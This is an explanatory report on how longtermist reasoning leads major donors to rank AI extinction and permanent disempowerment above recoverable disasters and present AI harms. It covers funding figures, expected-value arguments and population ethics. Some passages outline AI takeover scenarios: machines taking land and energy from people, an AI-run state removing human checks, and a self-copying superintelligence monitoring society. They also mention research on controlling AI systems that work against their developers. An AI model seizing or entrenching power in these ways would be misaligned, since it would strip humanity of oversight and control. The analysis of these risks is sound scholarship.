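# Longtermism and the priority of extinction over lesser harms in AI safety funding

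## What is being ranked, and who pays for it

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. A more demanding version, strong longtermism, holds that the most important feature of today's choices is their effect on the far future. Both have had unusual practical influence for philosophical theses, much of it in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Outside the AI companies, a few very rich donors pay for a large part of that work. They have put most of their AI safety money into preventing human extinction and the permanent loss of human control, and less into addressing smaller catastrophes and the harm AI systems already cause.

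That order of priority is a ranking of harms. It helps to have the harms clearly apart before looking at the money.

### Four kinds of harm

Extinction means the death of every human being. In one version of the worry about AI, machines run industry without human help and gradually take over the land and energy that people need to live, until nobody is left. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which steers much of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's giving, warns applicants that AI "could entirely replace the human species" if humanity is careless. It also cites a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heads of major AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field signed it.

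Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive but takes away their control over the future. Control may pass to AI systems or to a small group that uses them. Past dictators depended on people who could refuse an order or change sides. A ruler whose police, army and civil service all consisted of AI systems would not depend on such people, and no later generation might be able to remove him or his heirs.

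An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or through permanent disempowerment, which leaves survivors in a state they can never escape. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. It is broader than extinction risk, although people often use the two terms as synonyms.

A non-existential catastrophe may kill or impoverish millions or even billions of people, but civilisation recovers from it. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI tools to engineer a virus, and the virus kills 200 million people before vaccines stop it. *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder discussed here, lists viruses of this sort among the biggest risks to humanity. A worse virus from the same laboratory might kill everyone, and it would then belong under extinction, because the category depends on the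 outcome, not the cause. This makes grants hard to sort, since money for detecting new pathogens early works against both viruses. When Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised the same call for proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said that AI could lower the barriers for people seeking novel biological weapons, and it described this danger as existential risk.

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and the exploitation of workers. In one example, police arrest an innocent man because face-recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a crime. Newer complaints concern chatbots. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) mentions critics' worries about AI tools' effect on mental health, rising energy use and shifting labour markets. The word "present" refers only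 to when a harm happens, not to how many people suffer it or whether it will grow.

Whether a harm is existential depends on whether humanity eventually recovers, which requires predictions about centuries that nobody alive will see. A collapse that kills nine people in ten might interrupt civilisation or end it permanently, so two people can agree on the death toll and still disagree about whether the event is existential.

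### Expected value and basis points

Donors who compare such harms usually reason in expected value. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

One imaginary grant is certain to save 1,000 lives. Another has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a billion people. The second grant saves 10,000 lives in expectation, ten times as many as the first, even though it has a 99.999% chance of saving nobody.

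Because changes in existential risk are small, the field measures them in basis points, a unit borrowed from finance. One basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.01%. Here it refers to an absolute reduction, so a programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99% reduces it by one basis point. Cutting a 10% risk by 0.01% of its value would reduce it by only a tenth of a basis point. With roughly 8 billion people alive, reducing extinction risk by one basis point means about 800,000 fewer deaths in expectation, not counting future generations.

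### The donors

The biggest donors by far are Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. They give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. In late 2025 Forbes India put Moskovitz's fortune at $11 billion and the foundation's assets at roughly another $10 billion. The magazine traces the couple's early interest in AI to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. Their AI giving began about a decade ago with $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In 2017 Good Ventures gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Moskovitz also invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic in 2021. The couple moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly, Tuna said,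 to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

Good Ventures makes most of its grants on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. The organisation began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to signal that it wanted to advise other donors too. When announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, and that other donors had supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than double that in 2025.

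Coefficient Giving pays for most of the work on AI catastrophe, but it is not purely a longtermist funder and also does a great deal for people alive today. The largest share of the couple's giving to the end of 2025 went to global health, such as malaria prevention and vitamin A supplements, and GiveWell reports a commitment of $175 million for its own recommendations in 2026. Farm animal welfare gets money as well. A later section covers the separate rules for the giving that benefits people alive today.

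Jaan Tallinn is the second large individual donor. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024, against a commitment of $42 million. Much of his giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where evaluators called Recommenders each estimate how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant organisation, and revise their estimates as they argue with one another. Tallinn then states how far he wants to defer to each Recommender, software simulates many ways of dividing the money, and he makes some final adjustments. The fund's first round, in 2019, distributed about $2 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*). The 2025 round came to almost $35 million.

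Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds for them. By its own account, it directed more than $50 million in 2025 to over 50 projects on catastrophic and existential risks, including nuclear weapons. Anyone can give to its public Emerging Challenges Fund, but that fund raised only $1.5 million in 2025, from 2,171 donors. Donors of more than $100,000 get access to private funds for frontier AI, nuclear weapons policy and "digital sentience", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Longview sends its reports on the private funds directly to donors instead of publishing them, so outsiders know less about where that money goes.

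The Long-Term Future Fund is smaller and belongs to Effective Altruism Funds, a set of pooled funds open to the public. It has filled a different gap by making many modest grants to individual researchers and students. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cannot recommend money to an individual without a sponsoring organisation, and a large foundation rarely has the staff time to examine a grant of $30,000.

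Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and some of his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. It aimed to give at least $100 million that year to projects for the long-term future, and possibly as much as $1 billion, which would have put it on a level with Open Philanthropy. In November 2022 the exchange collapsed and the fund's staff resigned together. Organisations that had planned around its money had to look for other funders, and the field went back to depending mostly on Moskovitz and Tuna.

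### What the totals cover

The figures below for Coefficient Giving come from its update *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published around the start of September. Those for Tallinn's fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, come from its yearly announcements, including *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
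| Coefficient Giving: technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving: biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by about September |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund: all causes | about $24 million | about $35 million | $20–40 million planned |

Coefficient Giving's AI funding doubled in a year and is on course to nearly triple in the next. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025 and about ten times what Tallinn's fund expected to distribute in its 2025 round. Its reasoning therefore matters more to the field than that of any other donor on this list. It says it is moving quickly because AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, and because it wants the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting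 on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

These totals count commitments, which can cover several years of spending. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A few grants of this size can change a year's total substantially, and the money may not be spent until 2028. The 2026 figure is also a forecast.

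The AI line covers technical research, security, and field-building, which means recruiting and training people and supporting the organisations they work in. Biosecurity is a separate line, even where the worry is a virus designed with AI. The description omits policy work, although Coefficient Giving pays for it and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead it in Washington. If the AI line does leave policy out, the organisation's full spending on AI is higher than the table shows. AI companies and governments also pay for their own safety research, which is additional to this spending.

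Adding up each donor's grants would not give an accurate total for the field, because donors fund one another and the sum could count some dollars twice. Coefficient Giving, for example, supported Longview in its early years and gives other organisations money to regrant.

None of these figures sorts the money by the four kinds of harm, which is their largest limitation here. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff describe their aim as addressing "catastrophic risks from AI", which covers both disasters humanity would recover from and those it would not. Tallinn's fund comes closest to a breakdown. Besides its main track, it has a Freedom Track, on preventing AI from concentrating authority, and a Fairness Track, on using AI to "empower the disempowered". The Freedom Track overlaps with permanent disempowerment, and the Fairness Track comes closest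 to present harms.

Even there, the numbers are a poor measure of spending on present harms. In 2025 the three Fairness Recommenders accounted for $1.8 million of the $34.33 million recommended, or about 5%. Applicants could also flag their own projects, and those with a fairness flag received $14.31 million, about 42%, most of it for projects that also claimed to serve freedom. The Fairness Recommenders recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University and the same sum for FAR AI, a technical safety laboratory. The fund itself says that its evaluators crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the split by track means less than it seems to.

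So the evidence for the ranking lies mostly in donors' stated aims and the kinds of organisation they choose, and their stated reasons vary. The manager of Longview's Digital Sentience Fund, answering a critic, said the fund's goal was to make the long-term future go well, assuming AI does not take over, which is an explicitly longtermist aim. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a writer on AI who served as a Freedom Recommender that year, says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he remains mainly focused on groups that help "ensure AI does not kill everyone", which a person could want without considering the far future. Coefficient Giving's update on its AI spending argues from how soon powerful AI may come and how unready the world is, and makes no appeal to future generations.

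A budget, then, does not show which beliefs the funder needed to arrive at it. These could include the premises that the future may be enormous, that people who do not yet exist count, that expected value is the right guide even when probabilities are tiny, and that a donor should divide money between causes in a particular way. The rest of this report examines which of these premises produce the ranking and what remains of it without them.

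## How the size of the future makes extinction outweigh other losses

The case for putting extinction far above other disasters depends mostly on how many people could live in the future if humanity survives. A philosopher made the central comparison in 1984 when writing about nuclear war, long before donors funded AI safety.

### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone would dispute that this order runs from best to worst. Parfit thought most people see the larger gap between peace and the 99% war, but he believed that the gap between the 99% war and the total war was "very much greater".

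With 8 billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. Parfit's claim that the second step is the greater loss therefore rests on the time after the war. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted one day, everything so far would fit into less than a second. After the 99% war, the 80 million survivors could rebuild, and their descendants could live through the rest of that history.

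Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would regret the loss of future happiness. People who care little about that total but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world would agree because the highest achievements probably lie ahead. One can therefore accept the comparison without being a utilitarian, although later authors' calculations based on it mostly count lives.

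In his example, Parfit assumes that the surviving 1% would recover. If they died out instead, both wars would end in extinction. He also compares outcomes that are certain, whereas a donor can only change how likely each outcome is.

### Bostrom on safety and speed

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, extended the comparison beyond the Earth. He started from the idea that stars are burning with nobody to use their energy, and estimated how many lives that energy could support.

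The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly ten trillion (10¹³) stars. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then power 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling these stars loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences, he repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still finds a loss of more than ten trillion possible lives per second.

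Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, even though such figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. People today might hurry or delay the settlement of space by years or decades, but galaxies last for billions of years, so extinction would destroy far more time than delay. If the settled future would last one billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves 10 million years in expectation. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years". By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause to make a technology safer is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. His advice to utilitarians is "Minimize existential risk!", though he adds that anyone who cares only about people already alive would have to give speed more weight.

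Bostrom used the phrase in his title, "astronomical waste", for the value lost through delay, but several later writers quoted in a reference entry also titled *Astronomical waste* use it for what extinction would destroy.

Bostrom has also proposed a rule of thumb, which he named maxipok, for people acting out of impartial concern for humanity. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A donor who follows maxipok divides possible futures into those with an existential catastrophe and those without one. A century in which a pandemic kills a billion people and humanity then recovers goes into the same group as a century with no pandemic. Several philosophers object that this division is too blunt, and a later section covers their arguments.

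### The formula

Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), turned these ideas into an explicit argument. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some things people could do now would change the long-run course of history by an amount that is not ridiculously small, and Beckstead counts an improvement of one millionth as large enough. He concludes that, from a global perspective, doing what is best for that long-run course matters most.

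The calculation underneath is that an existential risk of x% takes x% off the expected value of the future. Let V be the expected value of the future if no existential catastrophe happens, and p the probability that one does. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value behind, then

expected value = (1 − p) × V

Lowering p by some amount raises the total by that amount multiplied by V. For a donor, this becomes:

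**value of a grant = reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe × expected value of the future**

"The future" here means the future humanity gets if it avoids the catastrophe. A given reduction in risk is worth the same whatever the starting level, so going from 10% to 9.99% is worth as much as going from 1% to 0.99%.

Beckstead thought there were ways to gain from a large V besides lowering existential risk. Teaching the next generation slightly better values might improve the whole future by some fraction, and a lasting 1% improvement would be worth as much as lowering existential risk by one percentage point. He still considered risk reduction potentially the most attractive option, partly because it can work even if we know very little about what the far future will be like. He also quotes a late remark of Parfit's, "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history",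 which goes further than Parfit's comparison of the two wars because it states a priority. Beckstead was more cautious, writing that he did not have great confidence in his own thesis.

### How many future people?

Both factors in the formula are hard to estimate. Toby Ord concentrated on the probability in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI the largest single contributor at one in ten. Greaves and MacAskill made the most careful attempt to multiply the two factors in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). The paper also appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection by supporters and critics, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

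The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill begin with a humanity that never leaves the Earth and lasts about a million years, within the usual range for a mammal species. At ten billion lives per century, that makes a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) future people. If biological humans fill the Milky Way, the number rises to 10³⁶, and with digital minds to 10⁴⁵. Because these numbers are so far apart, the largest one dominates the average. Even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans adds 10³² expected lives. A 50% chance that there will be no future people at all has a much smaller effect, since it only halves the expected number.

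Greaves and MacAskill believe that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴. But they sympathise with the worry that the argument would then depend on tiny chances of science-fiction futures, so they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. They compare the results with insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save a life for around $4,000. The table shows how many lives, or the equivalent, they calculate $100 would save.

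| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| NASA's asteroid survey, already done | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, counting near-term lives only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

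For their AI figure, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, well below the 1–10% they report as typical expert judgment. They estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives an absolute risk reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or a tenth of a basis point.

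On the smallest population estimate, bednets are worth more than either pandemic preparation or the search for the remaining asteroids, and the completed asteroid survey is worth only twice as much as bednets. AI safety is the only item still worth far more than bednets, by a factor of 4,000, but it has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, whereas Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Surveys of researchers give some support to the 0.1% figure, but the 1% figure is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgment.

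They try a very pessimistic case with 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and a billion dollars that removes only 0.001% of that chance. In this case, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, far fewer than $100 spent on bednets. They consider this combination unreasonable but accept that the matter is contentious. Somewhat less pessimistic assumptions would also put bednets ahead, as long as the combined errors cut the original figure by a factor of more than 4,000.

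The argument also depends on how much money is already in the field. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Open Philanthropy was spending under $30 million a year on AI risk, and they called this neglect crucial to their argument. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, as much as their whole hypothetical programme. Greaves and MacAskill also think returns probably diminish fairly strongly, in which case the second billion should achieve less than the first. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, which covers a few risks at today's levels of spending. They leave open whether the far future would still come first after very large investments.

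### Where a recoverable disaster drops out

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives another route to an expected 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) future people. It assumes only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion lives per century until then. The calculation leaves out every other future, including those with space travel or digital minds.

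A funder could compare three grants of $10 million. The first goes to AI safety and, at Greaves and MacAskill's rate, lowers existential risk by one in ten million. The second, a hypothetical one, takes one percentage point off the chance of the engineered virus imagined earlier, which kills 200 million people before civilisation recovers. The third buys bednets.

| Grant of $10 million | Expected lives, counting only people alive now | Expected lives, counting 10¹⁴ future people |
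|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 800 | 10 million |
| Defence against the virus | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bednets | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The virus grant changes the probability of its disaster 100,000 times as much as the AI grant does. If only people alive now count, the virus grant is easily the best and the AI grant is the worst, although that depends partly on the deliberately low 0.1% risk. If the hundred trillion future people also count, the AI grant is worth five times as much as the virus grant. With 10²⁴ future people, it would be worth 50 billion times as much.

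The reversal happens because the formula multiplies existential risk by the whole future, while the deaths from the virus remain a fixed number. If civilisation recovers, later generations are as numerous and as well off as they would have been anyway. The virus therefore takes 200 million lives out of a hundred trillion, or two parts in a million, which is equivalent to a fiftieth of a basis point of existential risk. Even Parfit's 99% war, which kills 7.92 billion people, would count for less than one basis point if the survivors fully recovered. This result holds even if these deaths are important, because they are very few compared with the number of future lives.

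Harms that AI causes today likewise become less important by comparison unless they alter the long-run course of history. Beckstead applied this reasoning to the suffering of animals on factory farms. He came to consider this cause much less important relative to others because he believed that reducing this suffering would do very little to shape the far future.

A recoverable disaster counts for more if it raises the risk of a later existential catastrophe. If the virus raised that risk by two in a million, perhaps by setting off a war, the increase would count for as much as all 200 million deaths. Anyone who accepts the formula would therefore worry about such a virus mainly because civilisation might not recover.

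### Why permanent disempowerment counts beside extinction

So far the formula has assumed that an existential catastrophe leaves nothing of value behind, which fits extinction but not permanent disempowerment. A more general version subtracts whatever remains. If W is the value of the future after the catastrophe, then lowering its probability is worth

reduction in probability × (V − W)

Extinction would destroy all the value the future could have had, while a disaster from which humanity fully recovers would destroy almost none of it. Permanent disempowerment could fall anywhere in between, or even be worse than extinction. If people live on under AI rule with a tenth of the value their future could have had, the loss is 90% as bad as extinction. If their lives are so miserable that it would be better not to live them, the future has negative value and the outcome is worse than extinction.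 The number of people who die in the takeover, which could be zero, barely affects the total loss.

Greaves and MacAskill describe both disempowerment and extinction as "persistent states", conditions that the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity is not going to evolve again. They think rule by a superintelligent AI system could be another. Such a system would not age, could copy itself as easily as people copy software, and might be able to monitor all of society. A dictator could hand power to an AI system with his goals before he died, which would solve the succession problem that has troubled past dictatorships. The population under such a regime might be enormous and spread to other stars, since many goals are easier to pursue with more resources and workers. Many of the workers might be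 AI systems whose welfare matters morally.

The case for permanence is much weaker for an AI tyranny than for extinction. Everyone agrees that extinction is permanent, but no government has ever lasted a million years, and the claim that an AI regime could do so rests on reasoning about machines that do not exist yet. Permanence matters greatly to the comparison because a tyranny that lasted ten thousand years and then collapsed would take up about 1% of a million-year future. Hundreds of generations would live under oppression, but on this scale the loss would still count as mostly recoverable.

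### What the formula takes for granted

To use the formula, a donor has to give future people full weight. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state part of this requirement in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*: the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Even a small annual discount greatly changes the result. If 100 million people are born each year for as long as humanity lasts, and a donor values each life 1% less for every year it is in the future, the whole future adds up to at most about ten billion lives, which is not many more than the number of people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument fails with even a modest discount of this kind. They report that moral philosophers almost unanimously reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists 38% agreed with a zero rate.

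Giving future lives full weight also means accepting that adding a good life makes the world better, as the total view holds. Person-affecting views deny or greatly limit this claim, so under them the loss from extinction may be roughly the harm to people alive at the time. The formula also assumes that future lives will be good on average. If they are not, V could be negative, and a longer future would be a loss.

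The argument also assumes that surviving the present danger leads to a long future. Multiplying by all of V gives a grant credit for every later century, even though another danger might end humanity soon after the grant helps avert this one. If background risk stays high, escaping the present danger may gain humanity only a few centuries, and V would be far smaller than a hundred trillion lives.

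Finally, the donor must trust expected value even when the probabilities are very small. The $10 million AI grant has a 99.99999% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. A $100 donation has about one chance in a trillion of preventing a catastrophe. If large enough stakes can always make up for small enough odds, the same reasoning seems to favour pursuing ever larger gains at ever smaller odds. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Beckstead devoted two chapters of his thesis to the problem. He argued that rejecting fanaticism means giving up other principles that seem very obvious, and wrote that he had no solution.

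## What each view of future people says about extinction and disempowerment

The formula in the last section multiplies existential risk by the number of people who could live in the future. That makes sense only if adding happy people to the world makes it better. Philosophers disagree about this, and on some views permanent disempowerment is worse than extinction.

The central task of population ethics is to rank outcomes that differ in how many people ever live and in who those people are. Philosophers call such a ranking a population axiology. An axiology covers only which outcome is better, so someone can accept one and still think that some ways of bringing about the better outcome are wrong, as Greaves notes in *Population axiology*.

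Some invented numbers make the views easier to compare. In this example, each life has a wellbeing score, where zero means a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. 8 billion people are alive now, and 100 trillion more will live if humanity survives.

- **Long flourishing future:** the later lives all score 80.
- **Extinction:** the 8 billion die early, each losing 40 points, and nobody comes after them.
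- **Permanent disempowerment:** nobody dies in the takeover, but the later lives score only 10, which is just worth living. An AI system feeds and houses people and gives them no say in anything.
- **A tenth of humanity dies:** 800 million people lose 40 points each, civilisation recovers, and the later lives score 80.

The score for disempowerment is the most important guess here. Nobody knows what life under such a regime would be like.

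### Views that count everyone who ever lives

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing, whoever has it. Extinction eliminates 8 quadrillion points of future wellbeing and disempowerment eliminates 7 quadrillion, so the two are similarly bad. The deaths of 800 million people eliminate 32 billion points, about four millionths of the loss from extinction.

Two points in favor of the total view are that it is simple and that most people are glad to exist. Its best-known difficulty is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. His original version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), starts with at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life. The total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example,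 ten billion lives at 80 points each total 800 billion points, which is less than the total for a trillion lives at 1 point each.

This matters for AI because a disempowered population could be very large. If the regime settled other planets and kept ten times as many people at a score of 10, the total would be 10 quadrillion points. That is more than in the free and flourishing future, so someone who holds the total view would have to consider it a better outcome.

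The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion by dividing total wellbeing by the number of people who ever live. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, write that on this view, other things being equal, humanity's continuation and expansion are "matters of relative indifference". But they add that living standards have risen over the centuries, so further generations at today's level would raise the all-time average. Suppose 120 billion people have lived so far, with an average score of 20. Extinction would leave the average near 20, while a flourishing future would lift it almost to 80, so extinction would be a serious loss. The disempowered future would be worse than extinction, because it would pull the average down to about 10.

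The average view has an ugly consequence of its own. It implies that adding one miserable person can be better than adding several people with good lives, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. If 100 people have a welfare level of 80, adding one person at −20 lowers the average to about 79, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to about 77.

The argument from huge numbers may also apply to donors who hold the average view. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), show that many views that do not simply add up wellbeing converge with views that do when there is a large enough "background population" that our choices cannot affect. If N people have an average wellbeing of b, adding n people with wellbeing w changes the average by n(w − b)/(N + n). When N is far larger than n, this is close to n(w − b)/N, which grows in proportion to the number of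 people added. The 120 billion humans who have lived so far are too few to produce this effect when the number added is a hundred trillion. That would take a much larger background population, perhaps one including all the animals that have ever lived.

Critical-level views keep the addition but subtract a fixed amount, α, from each life:

value = number of people × (average wellbeing − α)

With α at 20, a life at 10 counts as −10, so the disempowered future is worth −1 quadrillion points and extinction is better, even though everyone in that future has a life worth living. This happens because the view counts lives below α as negative, which is also how it blocks the repugnant conclusion. Greaves describes a dilemma for defenders of these views. A low α allows a huge population with lives only slightly above it to rank higher than a smaller population with much better lives, which looks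 much like the repugnant conclusion. A high α makes it worse to add many decent lives than to add a few miserable ones.

Variable value theories are compromises that behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. They also lead to the sadistic conclusion, at least in their usual form.

### Views that count particular people

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody in particular. The philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 statement, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people," remains the usual summary of these views.

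In the strictest version, only people who exist at the time of the decision count. Extinction is then a loss of 320 billion points, all from the 8 billion early deaths, and the death of a tenth of humanity is a loss of 32 billion. That makes extinction ten times as bad as the smaller catastrophe, compared with 250,000 times as bad on the total view.

Disempowerment still matters if only people alive today count. If AI systems took control in the next twenty years, most of these people would spend the rest of their lives under them. If each of the 8 billion lost 30 points of wellbeing, the total loss would be 240 billion points, three quarters of the loss from extinction. The loss could be small if wellbeing consists only of pleasant experience and the AI systems keep everyone comfortable, but it is much larger if living well includes having some control over one's own life. It also depends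 on timing, since a takeover in 2150 would affect hardly anyone alive today.

Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem when the victims are not yet alive. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's longtermist giving in the early 2020s, uses climate change to explain it in his dialogue *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*. Any large policy alters which sperm fertilises which egg. If we act to limit warming, different people will be alive in a century, and those who would have suffered on a hotter planet will never exist.

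The same goes for generations born under an AI regime. Without the takeover, other people would have been born instead of them. Since their lives are worth living, the takeover has not made them worse off. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that a tyranny lasting a million years wrongs only the people alive when it began, which few people can believe.

Non-Utilitarian Holden revises the view. If a certain number of people will live anyway, it is better for them to be well off, even if different people would exist in each case, but adding extra people is neither good nor bad. On this version, later generations lose 7 quadrillion points if the future is disempowerment instead of flourishing, just as on the total view, while the only loss from extinction is what the 8 billion people alive now lose. A donor who held this view would care far more about preventing permanent disempowerment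 than about preventing extinction.

The repair is hard to keep consistent. Ignoring effects on the present generation, if extra people are neutral, then a flourishing future and a disempowered one are each exactly as good as extinction. The two futures should then be equally good, but the flourishing one is plainly better. Some defenders answer that "neutral" means the outcomes cannot be compared, which removes the contradiction but also much of the guidance a donor wanted.

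Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. On this view, called the procreation asymmetry, a child's expected misery is a reason not to have it, but its expected happiness is no reason to have it. This fits how many people think about parenthood, but Utilitarian Holden argues that it can make extinction seem better than survival. If survival offers a 99% chance of a flourishing civilisation of 10¹⁸ people and a 1% chance of an equally large dystopia, it brings 10¹⁶ miserable lives in expectation. The asymmetry counts those lives in full and the happy ones for nothing, so it favours extinction. Non-Utilitarian Holden rejects this conclusion. Some philosophers soften the asymmetry by letting happy lives cancel out miserable ones without ever making the total positive.

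### When surviving is worse than extinction

Suffering-focused views give special weight to reducing suffering, and on the strictest versions nothing else matters. People who hold these views worry about suffering risks, the risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. For instance, a regime might punish whole populations or run vast numbers of digital workers that can feel pain.

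These views differ most from the total view on permanent disempowerment. In a modified version of the example, one in ten people under the AI regime has a terrible life, at −50, while the others stay at 10. The average is still positive, at 4, so on the total view this future is better than extinction. If suffering counts double, the average becomes −1 and extinction is better. In a good future with 1% of people at −50 and the rest at 80, suffering would have to count nearly 160 times as much as happiness for extinction to be better. On the strictest view, though, even that future is worse than an empty one.

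Suffering-focused views are appealing because happiness elsewhere does nothing for a person who is being tortured. But the strictest version implies that a painless end to all life would be better than any world with some pain in it. Hardly anyone who finds suffering especially urgent wants to act on that, and a view about which outcomes are better does not by itself oblige them to. They usually conclude that money should go toward reducing suffering in futures where humanity survives, rather than toward making survival more likely.

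The table sets out the verdicts under the original numbers, except where it mentions miserable lives.

| View | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | A tenth of humanity dies | Long flourishing future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Enormous loss | Seven eighths as bad as extinction | Four millionths as bad as extinction | Best |
| Average | Large loss, because future lives would beat past ones | Worse than extinction | Almost no effect on the average | Best |
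| Critical-level (α = 20) | Enormous loss | Worse than extinction | Tiny next to extinction | Best |
| Person-affecting: present people only | 8 billion early deaths and no further loss | Very bad if it comes soon | A tenth as bad as extinction | Good only for people alive now |
| Person-affecting: quality counts, numbers do not | 8 billion early deaths and no further loss | Enormous loss compared with flourishing | A tenth as bad as extinction | Far better than disempowerment |
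| Strict procreation asymmetry | Bad for those who die, but prevents miserable lives | Bad, and worse than extinction if enough lives are miserable | Bad for the victims | Worse than extinction if enough lives are miserable |
| Strict suffering-focused | Painful deaths, then no more suffering | Possibly the worst of all | Bad for the pain it causes | Worse than extinction unless suffering almost disappears |

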